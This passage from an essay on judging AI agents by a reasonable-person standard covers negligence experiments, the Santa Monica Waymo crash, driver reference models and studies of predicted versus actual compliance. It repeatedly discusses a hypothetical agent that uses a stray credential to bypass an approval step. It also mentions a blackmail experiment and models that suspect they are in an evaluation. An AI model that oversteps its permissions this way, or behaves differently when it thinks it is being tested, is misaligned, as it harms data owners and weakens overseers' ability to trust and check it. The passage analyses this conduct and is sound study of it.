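In 2025, Jaeger reported five more experiments, with 1,046 participants, using cases that fully described all three quantities in the Hand formula in plain language. This time people did weigh costs against benefits to some degree, and judged defendants more harshly when the precaution was worth its cost.

But people also judged conduct as more unreasonable when the expected harm was greater, and especially when harm was more probable, whether or not the precaution was worth its cost. The Hand formula can't explain this effect, which held for both property damage and personal injury, and for both individual and corporate defendants. It persisted even when participants were told what a cost–benefit analysis recommended.

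In the migration job, skipping approval created a 1% chance of $50,000 in damage. Suppose that at another company, skipping approval creates a 10% chance of $5,000 in damage. The expected loss is $500 in both cases, so the Hand formula treats them alike. Jaeger's results suggest that people would think worse of the agent that took the 10% risk.

He connects this to a theory of negligence based on Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy. On this theory, people are free and equal, so nobody may impose a significant risk on others without their consent, however much money doing so saves. In the strictest versions, the cost of the precaution is irrelevant. Ordinary people seem to give some weight to cost, but they give more weight to the risk itself than economists would recommend.

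At first sight, the two sets of results conflict, because cost-justification had no effect in 2021 but some effect in 2025. Part of the explanation may be the size of the earlier experiments. In the first two combined, 66.5% of verdicts went against defendants who had skipped a worthwhile precaution, and 63.3% against those who had skipped one that cost too much. Each figure comes from 394 verdicts, so if we treat the verdicts as independent, the standard error of the difference is

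√(0.665 × 0.335 / 394 + 0.633 × 0.367 / 394) = 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points. The true effect could therefore be anything from about −3 to +10 points. That leaves room for a modest effect of cost, though not for one as large as the 27-point effect of what others do.

Sample size probably isn't the whole explanation. In the second experiment of 2021, the expected harm could be 81 times larger in one version of a case than in the other, yet ratings didn't change. If people care about risk as much as the later results suggest, a difference that large should have had some effect. Most likely, the information about other people drew attention away from the risk. Someone who has just read that 90% of companies bought the safer truck can easily base a verdict on that, with little need to think about dollars. People do weigh burdens and risks when a case describes only those. One large experiment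 that varied all of these facts together would be a better test than comparing two separate projects.

If this explanation is right, a lawyer who showed jurors the office workers' 12% figure could distract them from how dangerous the shortcut was.

### Ten countries, and people with legal training

Nearly all of this work studied English-speaking Americans. Tobia and colleagues therefore repeated the 2018 study with 2,351 people in ten countries, using translations where necessary. Each person gave either the average, the ideal or the legally reasonable amount for all 33 quantities. For each country, the researchers counted how often the median reasonable amount was between the other two medians or equal to one of them.

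| Sample | Share of the 33 quantities that fit the hybrid pattern |
|---|---|
| Lithuania | 100% |
| Germany | 97% |
| Poland (general public) | 97% |
| Colombia | 94% |
| Spain | 94% |
| United States | 94% |
| Italy | 91% |
| Netherlands | 91% |
| Brazil | 85% |
| Poland (legal experts) | 85% |
| India | 30% |

Asked about loud events per year at a football field near a quiet neighbourhood, Italians put the average at 30, the ideal at 12 and the reasonable number at 20. Americans said 12, 6 and 10. The Italians' reasonable number was twice the Americans', but both groups placed it between the average and the ideal.

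The percentages are high partly because the researchers counted ties in favour of the hybrid view. For example, Americans gave 24 hours as the average, the ideal and the reasonable notice for a landlord to give before entering a home. This counted as fitting the hybrid view, although it fits the other two views equally well. When the researchers stopped counting ties this way, the share stayed above half everywhere except India, where it fell to zero, and Lithuania, where it fell from 100% to 48.5%. I therefore trust the general pattern more than any country's exact score.

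India is the clear exception, and the reason is uncertain. Its median "ideal" percentage of bullied pupils was also higher than its median "average" percentage, which was true nowhere else. It seems unlikely that people in India think more bullying would be better, so a problem with the translation or the sample is more plausible than a different idea of reasonableness. But if we discount a result because it looks odd, we should be equally careful with results that look right. The samples were not representative of their countries. The Lithuanians had a mean age of under 20 and were recruited by word of mouth, and the Colombians took part for extra course credit.

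Legal training doesn't seem to remove the pattern. The Polish legal experts followed it for 85% of the quantities, although there were only 53 experts, about 18 for each version of the questions. In a survey of more than 600 American law professors, which Tobia and colleagues also report, 84% accepted or leaned towards the view that what is ordinary or customary should inform legal judgements of reasonableness. The figure was 70% for what is good, such as what is just or fair, and 40% for what is efficient. More than half favoured both custom and goodness, as the hybrid view would predict.

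Training in law and economics may matter more. Before his 2021 experiments, Jaeger tried out the materials on a small class of students taking a joint degree in the two subjects, and nearly all applied a purely economic standard. People can evidently learn to judge by the Hand formula, though most have not.

### Evidence that "reasonable" is mostly a word of praise

Lucien Baumgartner and Markus Kneer studied how people use the word "reasonable" when no researcher is asking them for a number. According to Tobia and colleagues, Baumgartner and Kneer trained a computer model to distinguish three kinds of words. Descriptive words, such as "yellow", express no approval or disapproval. Evaluative words, such as "cruel" or "wise", express approval or disapproval as part of their meaning. Words of the third kind, such as "rainy", can be neutral but often suggest approval or disapproval in context.

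The model then classified uses of "reasonable" in comments on Reddit, an online discussion site. It put 53% in the evaluative group, 30% in the group that includes "rainy", and 17% in the purely descriptive group. If "reasonable" simply meant "average", most uses should have been descriptive.

This is strong evidence against the statistical view. It is also a reason to doubt that Jaeger's 2021 results show reasonableness is chiefly about what others do. His participants were given a percentage, but real jurors rarely get one. Reddit users don't get one either, and they mostly seem to be expressing approval.

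The Reddit study is weaker evidence against the hybrid view. The evaluative group includes words like "courageous", which both describe and praise a person, so a word that combined the common and the good might well belong there. People on Reddit also call prices, arguments and requests reasonable, which may tell us little about how they would judge a careless act. Still, the study and the greater weight of the ideal in Tobia's legal questions together suggest that the average and the ideal do not count equally. When ordinary people call conduct reasonable, they probably mean that it is good enough, and what others do helps determine how good it has to be.

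### What this means for the three positions

If the hybrid view is roughly right, a count of what people do supplies only one of the two things ordinary people consider when they judge what is reasonable. The company knows that 12% of its workers used the credential, but it would also have to ask what a worker should ideally have done, and then how much allowance to make for people falling short of that. Anyone can still judge agents purely by a sample of real conduct, but they can't count on the public to call the result "reasonable".

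Tobia's participants gave their own estimates of the average, which may be badly wrong, as the obstetricians were about steroids. So the statistical half of an everyday reasonableness judgement comes from what people believe about others. Jaeger's experiments suggest that people adjust when given a figure. This is a good argument for conduct panels even on the hybrid view, because jurors could use a measured rate instead of guessing how many office workers use stray passwords.

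Judging agents by a careful and competent person fits the ordinary use of "reasonable" better. The British standard for self-driving vehicles is above the average driver but below perfection, which is about where most people place the reasonable amount of anything. The fit isn't exact, because lay judgements of negligence shift with what others do. If office workers became more careless with passwords, people would probably become more forgiving of a worker who used one carelessly. A careful and competent standard is meant to stay the same when common behaviour gets worse.

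These studies give some support, though less, to a standard that ignores human conduct. In Jaeger's first experiment, 42% of participants found the defendant negligent even when most others would also have skipped the precaution and it cost more than it was worth. He suggests that some of them may have been applying something close to strict liability, in which whoever causes the harm pays for it. Many people may therefore be more willing to hold a company responsible for its agent than the word "reasonable" would suggest. A rule that bans agents from using credentials they weren't issued isn't a definition of "reasonable", so findings about what people mean by that word can't refute it.

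None of these experiments, nor any that Tobia and colleagues review, used an AI agent as the actor. Jaeger's defendants were companies or individual people. Researchers have asked people to rate AI systems for blame, but that is a different question from whether the conduct was reasonable. If a juror judging an agent that used a stray credential learned that 12% of office workers do this but only 1% of comparable agents do, we don't know which figure she would treat as the relevant average.

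We also don't know whether jurors would think about the risk from a single run, where harm is unlikely, or from all of a model's runs together, where harm is almost certain. Which one they consider could easily change the verdict, since probability had a strong effect in Jaeger's later experiments.

### Should the law follow ordinary usage?

We could know exactly how people use "reasonable" and still not know what standard an agent should meet. Tobia and colleagues claim only that legal theorists should study the ordinary concept, and stay neutral on whether the law should follow it. In earlier articles, Tobia and Jaeger each argued that the legal standard should depend partly on what people actually do.

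The best argument for following ordinary usage is that the law leaves this question to a jury of lay people so that a community can set its own expectations of conduct. Jaeger imagines a judge who understands reasonableness in purely economic terms and dismisses a claim before trial because the missing precaution would have cost too much. The judge has taken the decision away from the jury and made it by a test the jury would not have used. Ordinary usage also gives people fair warning, because they can follow a standard that no court has yet spelled out only if it resembles one they already have.

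The best argument against following ordinary usage is that it contains things almost nobody wants in the law. People judge the same act as less reasonable when it turns out badly, and many legal scholars treat this as a bias that courts should correct. Roseanna Sommers found that the everyday idea of consent is compatible with serious deception, and suggested that the legal idea should not be. If a prejudice is widespread, a standard based partly on what is common may partly excuse it. We therefore need some basis other than ordinary usage for deciding which of its features to keep.

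I think this second argument settles that usage isn't binding, but it doesn't show that usage is irrelevant. A legal standard that departs from what most people mean by "reasonable" should have a reason, and should preferably use another word.

Tobia also has an argument based on legal doctrine rather than on how people talk. In criminal law, a reasonable provocation can reduce murder to manslaughter. An ideal person would never kill when provoked, so under a purely prescriptive standard it seems this defence would never apply. It makes sense only because ordinary people sometimes lose control. Likewise, the law on misleading advertising protects consumers who are likely to be misled, even if they ought to have read more carefully.

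A defender of the prescriptive view can answer that the law ought to make allowances for human weakness. On this account, facts about ordinary people are among the reasons for choosing a standard, but they are not part of what "reasonable" means. The two accounts will usually lead to the same verdict for human defendants, but they may not for AI agents. If common behavior matters because the law makes allowances for fear, anger and fatigue, there is little reason to extend those allowances to software, and an agent should be held to a standard nearer the ideal. If it matters because it shows which precautions are practical, or what other people have come to expect, it is relevant to AI agents too.

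The argument from fair warning also changes when the defendant is a developer. An ordinary driver can't be expected to study a technical standard before driving, so the law has to use ideas the driver already has. A company that trains AI agents can read a detailed rule about credentials and test its agents against it. But the people whose records the agents handle will rely on their everyday sense of what is reasonable when they decide whether to trust the company. The developer therefore has a practical reason to learn what that sense is, even where the law uses a stricter rule.

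## What counts as the same situation

Anyone who asks what a person would have done in an agent's place has to decide how much of the agent's situation the person shares, and whether the person takes over at the moment of the emergency or some time before it. Either choice can reverse the verdict. After a crash in California in January 2026, a company and one of its critics both compared a driverless car with a good human driver but reached opposite conclusions, largely because they started the comparison at different moments.

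### The Santa Monica crash

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January, a Waymo taxi with nobody aboard hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The US National Transportation Safety Board set out the preliminary facts in March in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The taxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, on the side away from the taxi, and quickly crossed the street between that car and the large SUV ahead of it. The taxi, travelling at 17 mph, braked but struck her near its right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

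The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph. A 15 mph zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, which a car at 17 mph covers in 1.6 seconds. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reported that police said the girl had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard.

Waymo reported in its blog post *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that the taxi detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car's energy rises with the square of its speed, so a car at 14 mph carries more than five times as much as one at 6 mph. If the model is right, a human with perfect attention but no extra caution could have hurt her much more.

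Phil Koopman, the safety researcher whose criticism of fleet statistics came up earlier, thinks this is the wrong human to compare against. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that a careful and competent driver responds to the risks around her before anyone runs out. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and in his view a child appearing from between cars is normal at school drop-off. He makes the same point about a robotaxi from another company, Zoox, that struck a car door as it opened. The company called contact unavoidable, but a careful driver might have expected the door to open and moved over. In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, he says that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones, but old drivers have much better safety records.

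Koopman is right that Waymo's comparison leaves out everything before the girl appeared. But his claim that a careful driver would have been going slower is also an assumption. The taxi was already 8 mph below the limit, and neither side has offered measurements of how fast careful drivers pass that queue on a school morning. A researcher with a speed gun could measure this in a week. An average of 16 mph would greatly weaken Koopman's criticism, while an average of 10 mph would greatly weaken Waymo's defence.

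A panel's judgment also depends on how the scene is described. Waymo wrote that the child came out from behind a tall SUV, and the first official report described the SUV as double-parked. The NTSB's video evidence shows a line of cars waiting at a stop sign beside a school, with a child getting out of one of them. A panel that heard about the line of cars would probably see more reason to slow down than one that heard only about a parked SUV. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the government, has asked Waymo to release its video because it would show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

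NHTSA, the national road safety regulator, has taken up the broader question. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the taxi showed "appropriate caution" given the school, the hour and the children nearby. NHTSA also asked how Waymo maps school zones and how its vehicles recognise groups of children, according to the questions reproduced in Waymo's reply. These questions go back well before the girl stepped out, some as far as the design of the software. Neither agency appears to have published a finding yet. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a November report on a separate inquiry, mentions the Santa Monica investigation without giving an outcome.

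### What two miles an hour would have changed

A short calculation shows how much depends on the human driver's speed. It is an illustration and does not reproduce Waymo's model. Assume a driver who takes 1.15 seconds to react and then brakes at once at 7.6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. If she starts at speed v and hits the child at speed u, the distance between her and the child when the child appears is

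d = 1.15v + (v² − u²) / (2 × 7.6)

The human driver in Waymo's model starts at 17 mph (7.60 metres per second) and hits the child at 14 mph (6.26 metres per second). The driver covers 8.74 metres before braking and 1.22 metres while braking, so the distance d is about 10 metres. The next step is to change only the driver's speed, keeping the distance and reflexes the same.

| Speed when the child appears | Speed at impact |
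|---|---|
| 25 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | 7 mph |
| 14 mph | Stops just short |
| 10 mph | Stops with 3.5 metres to spare |

The taxi did far better than a driver at the legal limit, who would have hit the girl before touching the brake. It did only slightly better than a driver at 15 mph, and worse than drivers at 14 or 10 mph, who would not have hit her. Waymo and Koopman could therefore both be right about the human driver each has in mind.

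The assumptions about reaction time and braking don't change the result much, because the distance has to fit Waymo's figure of 14 mph under any of them. The driver at 15 mph hits the child at about 8 mph if her reaction time is 1.0 seconds, about 5.5 mph if it is 1.5 seconds, and about 6 mph if the brakes take 0.6 seconds to reach full force. The result would change more if Waymo's figure were wrong.

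The table also puts every driver 10 metres from the girl when she appears. Suppose instead that the driver at 15 mph was level with the taxi three seconds earlier and had been going 2 mph slower than it ever since. She would be 2.7 metres further back when the girl ran out, and would stop with about 2 metres to spare. The same driver, with the same speed and reflexes, hits the girl at 7 mph if the comparison starts when the girl appears, but misses her if it starts three seconds before. The girl might even have been out of the way by the time the car got close, since she came from the taxi's left and its right side struck her, so she had nearly crossed its path.

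But starting the comparison earlier doesn't work in every case. Koopman suggests that a careful driver might have taken another route, and if the comparison starts early enough, a driver could avoid any crash by staying at home. A workable rule is to start when the warning signs became available, rather than when the danger appeared. For the taxi, that was no later than when it let its passenger out in front of the school.

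### How reference driver models work

Waymo's attentive human is a reference driver model, which engineers place in a recorded or simulated conflict to calculate what a person would have done. The company calls it NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* explains that the model's reaction time varies with the situation and is measured from the moment of surprise, when events depart from what the driver expected. A driver reacts quickly when the car in front suddenly brakes hard, and more slowly when a situation develops gradually.

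Waymo describes this driver as one who "simply does not exist in the human population", because real people get tired and look away. In simulations based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, the modelled driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. These simulations began once a conflict was under way. An earlier Waymo study of the same crashes found that its software prevented more than half of the avoidable ones without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing down to let another car turn. Waymo's results therefore support Koopman's view that much of safe driving happens before the emergency, a part that the attentive-driver comparison leaves out.

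A model based on surprise could allow for some of this, since the timing depends on what the driver expects. A driver who expects children to run out should notice the first sign of one sooner than a driver who expects an empty road. But somebody has to choose those expectations, which is much the same as deciding how careful the imagined human is.

UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, contains two reference models that help decide which crashes a competent and careful human could have prevented. Manufacturers' systems should avoid those crashes. One of the situations covered is a slower car cutting in from the next lane.

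The simpler model does not respond to the other car until it has moved 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. The model then allows 0.4 seconds for perceiving the risk and 0.75 seconds for starting to brake, which add up to the 1.15 seconds in the calculation above. It brakes, at up to 7.6 metres per second squared, only if the cars would collide within two seconds at their current speeds.

The delay is the same however fast the other car moves across. Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide starts in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide. When it leaves the permitted zone, its side is still 0.475 metres from the lane marking. If it drifts at half a metre per second, it will be 10 centimetres over the marking when the model brakes. If it swerves at one metre per second, it will be 67 centimetres over.

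The other model predicts where both cars will go and brakes in proportion to the threat, gently at first and harder if a crash is imminent. It comes from *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022), a paper in the European Commission's research repository. The researchers objected that the regulation's existing models either did nothing or braked fully, whereas defensive drivers slow down comfortably in advance. Adding anticipation greatly changed how many crashes counted as unpreventable. A manufacturer whose system crashed could therefore have a defence under one model but not the other.

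### Testing the models on 38 near-crashes

Researchers can check such models against real drivers. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, took 38 near-crashes from an American study in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove with cameras and radar in their cars. In each, another car cut in abruptly and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers reconstructed both cars' movements, removed the volunteer's braking, and let each model take over. If the driver had not reacted, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

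The simpler model reacted in 34 events and braked later than the volunteer in 27 of them. The median delay was half a second. The model crashed three times, each time in an event where a car moved sideways quickly, as one would expect from the fixed delay. At the median, the volunteers braked when the other car was still 23 centimetres inside its own lane, and the model braked when the car was already 24 centimetres over the line.

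The anticipating model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the volunteer in 28 of the 38 events. Across all 38, it braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier. In five events it braked more than two seconds earlier, and in one it reacted to a car two lanes away.

None of the volunteers crashed in these events, because the sample included only near-crashes. Olleja and colleagues think leaving out crashes hardly matters, since only three of the 685 events they started from were crashes. They also excluded events in which the volunteer was distracted, which biases the sample towards good drivers. On the other hand, two-thirds of the drivers were under 35, and drivers who saw trouble coming and slowed gently would mostly not have triggered the recording. On balance, the researchers believe the volunteers were about average or somewhat worse. A careful and competent driver should then have braked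 earlier than they did, so comparing the simpler model with the volunteers was a generous test, and the model still failed it. It is harder to say whether the other model brakes too early, because a careful driver also brakes early, though presumably not for a car two lanes away.

If the model of a human driver brakes too late, the regulator will excuse the machine for crashes that a decent driver would have avoided. If the model brakes too early, it may avoid a crash because it slowed for a harmless wobble several seconds before, and the regulator will then blame the machine for a crash that no human could have prevented.

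Half a second is a large error at such short distances. In the Santa Monica illustration, a driver at 17 mph stops in time if she reacts within 0.81 seconds, and hits the child at full speed if she takes 1.31 seconds. The errors from motorway lane changes cannot be applied to a child on foot, and Waymo's model has no fixed delay and draws on data about real drivers. Still, a figure like 14 mph needs a margin of error, and Waymo's post included none. A regulator should ask for a test like this one from every manufacturer that chooses its own reference model.

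Occasionally we don't need a model because other drivers faced the same situation at the same time. On 12 January 2026, six vehicles illegally passed a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas, according to the NTSB. Land Line, a trucking magazine, reported that one of them was a Waymo. But to compare the Waymo with human drivers, we would also need to know how many vehicles stopped. If fifty waited, for example, the six that passed were a small minority.

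### What people change when they imagine a reasonable person

Jurors have no mathematical model, so they have to imagine the reasonable person. Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg, in *How to make a reasonable person* (2026), studied which of a defendant's features people carry over to the reasonable person they imagine. They wrote 11 short legal cases and listed 15 features of each defendant: five demographic facts such as age, five preferences or personality traits, and five actions. In one case, Nadia shoots her husband when he attacks her. Her features include being 34, having red hair, being timid and grabbing the revolver.

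Fifty people picked the features that a reasonable person in the same situation would also have had, and another fifty picked those that a reasonable person would not have had. The first group picked 59% of the features and the second picked only 6%, of which 95% were actions. People therefore seem to start from the defendant and correct a few things that she did. About a third of the features were picked by neither group, so people probably imagine only the parts of a reasonable person that they need.

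Separate participants had rated how normal each feature was, how relevant it was to the outcome and how much the defendant could control it. People mostly kept the normal features and changed the abnormal ones that were within the defendant's control.

In Nadia's case, the action people most often changed was her failure to seek help after an earlier visit to the emergency room, not the shooting. So the period they considered began long before the emergency, much as it does for Koopman. This is one case out of eleven, and its author had included the earlier episode among the options, but it suggests that a jury would look further back than the last second before a crash.

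People agreed less about whether the law should build a defendant's traits into the standard. Another fifty people rated possible standards from 0 to 100. On average, they gave a generic reasonable person 68, a standard based on the defendant's demographics 55, and one based on the defendant's dispositions 52. Opinion on the last two was split, with many ratings near 0 or 100.

Wu and colleagues used only human defendants, and it isn't obvious how to extend their findings to AI agents. Suppose an agent loses track of an instruction it received hours earlier. That may be normal for software but abnormal for an office worker, so a juror imagining a person in the agent's place could either give that person the same weakness or leave it out. It is also unclear whether the situation includes a strong tendency to finish every task, which the developer can control but the agent can't. A panel's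 designer has to settle these questions openly, because the members are unlikely to agree on the answers.

### Giving a person the agent's situation

For software agents, a good starting rule is to give the person the conditions the agent could not change at the time, but not the agent's own tendencies. The company with the migration job wants to know whether its agent is too ready to use stray passwords, so it should give its office workers the agent's deadline and tools. It should tell them to finish at any cost only if the agent's instructions included that.

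People should get the same instructions as the agent, word for word, including any standing orders it received before the job began. Small changes can matter, as an added instruction did for one model in the 2026 repeat of the blackmail experiment. A panel that sees only a summary may be judging a different situation.

An unfair comparison is easiest to miss when the people and the agent have different tools. An office worker who can't reach the manager by email will walk down the corridor to ask, which an agent can't do. Suppose the company runs its panel again with email as the only way to ask, and tells the manager not to reply. The share of people who use the credential might rise from 12% to 30%. If the agent uses it in 28% of its runs, it looks more than twice as bad as the first group and about the same as the second.

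Both comparisons are correct, but one is for judging the agent and the other is for judging the company. Comparing the agent with the people who had only email shows whether it chose worse than a person would have with the same options. Comparing it with the people who could walk down the corridor shows how much misuse the company could have prevented by giving the agent a better way to ask. A court could find no fault with the agent's choice and still blame the company, much as the tug owners were at fault for sending their captains out without radios.

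The workers' deadline should reflect how long the task takes them. If the agent can do the whole migration in 20 minutes and a person needs two days, the workers would miss a 20-minute deadline whether or not they waited for approval, so they would have nothing to decide. The company can give them a longer deadline and make the manager proportionately slower to reply, so that waiting is as likely to make them miss the deadline as it was for the agent.

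To account for memory, the company first has to find out what information the agent still had available when it acted. For example, the first file the agent opened may have contained a rule against borrowed passwords, but the agent could no longer see that file when it found the credential. The fair test of the agent's choice is then a comparison with workers who never see the rule. If the workers instead read the rule in the morning and act in the afternoon, the comparison tests the whole system, including the developer's decision to let an agent with that limit do long jobs. An agent may also have thousands of pages in view, more than any worker could keep in mind.

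Authority is the hardest part of the situation to copy because people bring their own. A senior employee who has worked with her manager for ten years may reasonably assume that he would forgive a sensible shortcut, but an agent has only the permission it was given. The workers in the comparison should therefore know exactly what the agent could approve by itself, and temporary staff would be a better match than people with a long history in the office.

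No panel can match all of this. A person can't read 3,000 files in a minute, so the company might have to give its workers a summary and start them at the point where the password is on the screen. That would repeat the problem with Waymo's comparison. Suppose the agent had spent the previous hour searching the files for a way around the approval step. If only 3% of workers would have searched for one, then at most 3% would have done what the agent did, even though 12% use the password when it is already on the screen. The panel should start where the agent first had a reason to stop and ask, which here was when it learned that it needed approval.

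### When the agent or the person suspects a test

A situation includes whether the person or AI agent in it believes it is real. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. This doesn't mean that the model was 96% sure, or that it would have behaved differently if it hadn't considered this. But a company can't assume that such a model would behave the same way in ordinary work, and Anthropic has said that the suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

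People also suspect that they are being tested, though perhaps less often than agents do. Suppose the company asks its 200 workers afterwards, and 80 say they suspected a test. Four of these 80 had used the credential (5%), compared with 20 of the other 120 (17%). The overall rate is still the original 24 out of 200, or 12%. Now suppose an agent that nearly always suspects a test uses the credential in 6% of its runs. That is half the rate for all workers, but no lower than the rate for workers who also suspected a test.

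Discarding the suspicious runs can leave too few for a precise estimate, and those left may be unrepresentative. If 96% of 1,000 runs are discarded, 40 remain, and a rate of 12% measured on 40 runs has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The model may have been suspicious whenever it thought hard about the job, which would leave only the careless runs. Similarly, the 80 workers who suspected a test may be more careful than the others.

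A better method is to vary the suspicion deliberately. The company could tell half of its workers, chosen at random, that the job is an exercise, and put the same sentence in half of the agent's runs. Comparing the halves would show how much the belief affects the workers and the agent. Some people behave better when they think someone is watching, while others take more risks when they think nobody can get hurt. The method works less well if the agent is already suspicious in every run, because the sentence then adds no new information. Researchers would first have to make the test more realistic.

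Under the Hand formula, a careful person in the earlier example would still wait for approval if she suspected a test but couldn't be sure. Waiting costs $200, and skipping approval causes an expected $500 of damage. If there is only a 1 in 10 chance that the job is real, the expected figures fall to $20 and $50. Both fall by the same proportion because a fake job has a fake deadline as well as fake records.

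The calculation changes if finishing the task has real consequences. A volunteer offered a $100 bonus for meeting the deadline can earn it whether or not the customer records exist. Waiting then has an expected cost of $120, compared with $50 of expected damage from the shortcut, so the formula favours the shortcut. An agent can develop a similar bias in training if it earns high scores for completing practice tasks in which nobody gets hurt. The company should pay its workers a flat fee, and should check how the developer rewarded the agent before deciding that the workers and the agent faced the same choice.

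The remaining option is to watch people and agents at their ordinary work for long enough that suspicion fades. The drivers in the near-crash study had cameras in their cars during a two-year project, and most of them presumably stopped thinking about it. A company could review its staff's and its agents' real migrations in the same way, with their knowledge. It couldn't control the details, since no two migrations would have the same deadline or the same exposed password, and it would need to review many more migrations to find cases that match.

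## Whether panel answers match what people do

Conduct panels are expensive and sometimes impossible, so most panels will consist of people answering questions. Their value depends on how closely the answers match what people do. Psychologists have tested that match by describing a situation to one group and putting another group in it.

### Forecasts compared with conduct

The best-known comparison comes from Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). He recruited 40 men from around New Haven, Connecticut, for what they believed was research on memory. Each man was told to give a "learner" in the next room an electric shock for every wrong answer, moving up one switch at a time from 15 volts to 450. The learner was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. If a man wanted to quit, the experimenter urged him on with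 up to four set phrases, the last of which was "You have no other choice, you must go on."

Milgram also described the experiment in detail to 14 psychology students at Yale and asked how 100 Americans would behave. Their estimates of how many would continue to 450 volts ranged from 0 to 3, with a mean of 1.2. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men (65%) did. Nobody stopped before 300 volts, although Milgram's colleagues had generally thought that few people, if any, would go past 240. The students largely agreed, yet their estimates were far too low, so agreement within a forecast panel is poor evidence that the forecast is right.

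Sommers and Bohns found that much milder pressure also produces a large gap between predictions and behavior, both in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (2024) and in an earlier experiment. They were interested in American police searches, which often depend on a person's consent. Courts ask whether a reasonable person would have felt free to refuse, and a judge answering that question is in much the same position as a member of a forecast panel.

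The earlier experiment, from 2019, used 203 students. An experimenter asked 103 of them to unlock their phones and hand them over to be taken out of the room "to check for some things". All but three complied (97%), 56 of them without hesitating. The other 100 students sat in the same laboratory and read a description of the same request. Of these, 28% said they would hand over their phones, and 14% said a reasonable person would. The students who had faced the request also reported feeling less free to refuse than the others expected to feel.

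In the 2024 follow-up, experimenters asked to read the search history on people's phones. Of those who only imagined the request, 27% said they would agree, but 92% of those actually asked agreed. Sommers and Bohns found a similar gap for requests to search bags and in a more representative sample. The gap persisted when they paid people for accurate predictions, so the forecasters weren't simply careless. Their 2019 research also compared paid guesses with records of traffic stops in Los Angeles, where drivers agreed to searches far more often than people guessed.

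In a second experiment from that research, the experimenter told people they could refuse. This didn't seem to change how free they felt or what they did. So a company's reminder to its office workers that they can always report failure may not remove the pressure to finish the job.

### A real dilemma with mice

People can also intervene more often in a real situation than hypothetical answers suggest. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn (2018) staged a version of the trolley problem with students at Ghent University. Each student saw two cages connected to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. A very painful but non-lethal shock would hit the five mice in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. (No mouse received a shock.) Of the 192 students in this setup, 16% did not press the button. Of another 83 who only read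 a description, 34% said they would not press it.

Bostyn also tested whether a person's answers to hypothetical dilemmas predicted what that person would do. Before the mouse dilemma, students had read ten other dilemmas and rated, on a five-point scale, how appropriate it was to harm one victim to save several. Among students who only read about the mice, each extra point multiplied the odds of saying they would press the button by 2.14. Among those who faced the dilemma in the laboratory, the multiplier was 1.35, which was not statistically significant. Bostyn concluded that answers to hypothetical dilemmas do not predict behaviour.

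Critics objected that a general preference measured on other dilemmas is not the same as a judgement about the mice. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, argued that the laboratory study was large enough to detect a link as strong as the one among students who only read about the mice. But the published result leaves more room for doubt than this suggests. It implies a standard error of about 0.36 for the logarithm of the laboratory multiplier, which is 0.30, so the 95% range for the multiplier is

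e^(0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.36) = 0.7 to 2.7

That range includes both 1, which would mean no link, and 2.14. The study therefore shows that the two groups chose differently, but not that people's answers are useless for predicting what they will do.

A later and larger project, reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, supports the more cautious reading. In two studies, 794 participants decided whether two people or one would receive a real, painful shock. Answers to imaginary dilemmas moderately predicted what participants did. Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest".

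Participants faced the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to share the pain more fairly. So even a conduct panel shows only what people do at one point in their experience with a choice. An office worker who borrowed a password last month and felt bad about it may not do so again. An agent with no memory of earlier sessions always faces the choice for the first time, so workers new to the situation are the better comparison.

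### Which way forecasts err

| Act | Said they or others would do it | Did it |
|---|---|---|
| Giving shocks up to 450 volts | 1.2% | 65% |
| Handing over an unlocked phone | 28% | 97% |
| Letting someone read a phone's search history | 27% | 92% |
| Leaving five mice to receive a shock | 34% | 16% |

In each of the first three rows, where somebody in the room is telling or asking a person to do something, people expect more resistance than there is. A 2001 study by Julie Woodzicka and Marianne LaFrance found the same pattern. About two-thirds of the people they asked expected to decline at least one question if a job interviewer asked them sexually harassing ones, but nobody who actually faced such questions declined any.

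The mouse experiment doesn't fit, because nobody was pressing the students to choose either way. It also isn't clear that the students behaved worse than forecast, since anyone who thinks it right to spare four extra mice will say they behaved better. So there is no general rule that people are less virtuous than they claim, though the obstetricians who overstated their use of steroids might suggest one.

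The size of the error also varies widely. Actual obedience in Milgram's experiment was 54 times the forecast, compliance with the phone request was about 3.5 times the forecast, and the share of people leaving the five mice was about half the forecast. A company therefore can't correct a panel's forecast by multiplying it by a standard factor.

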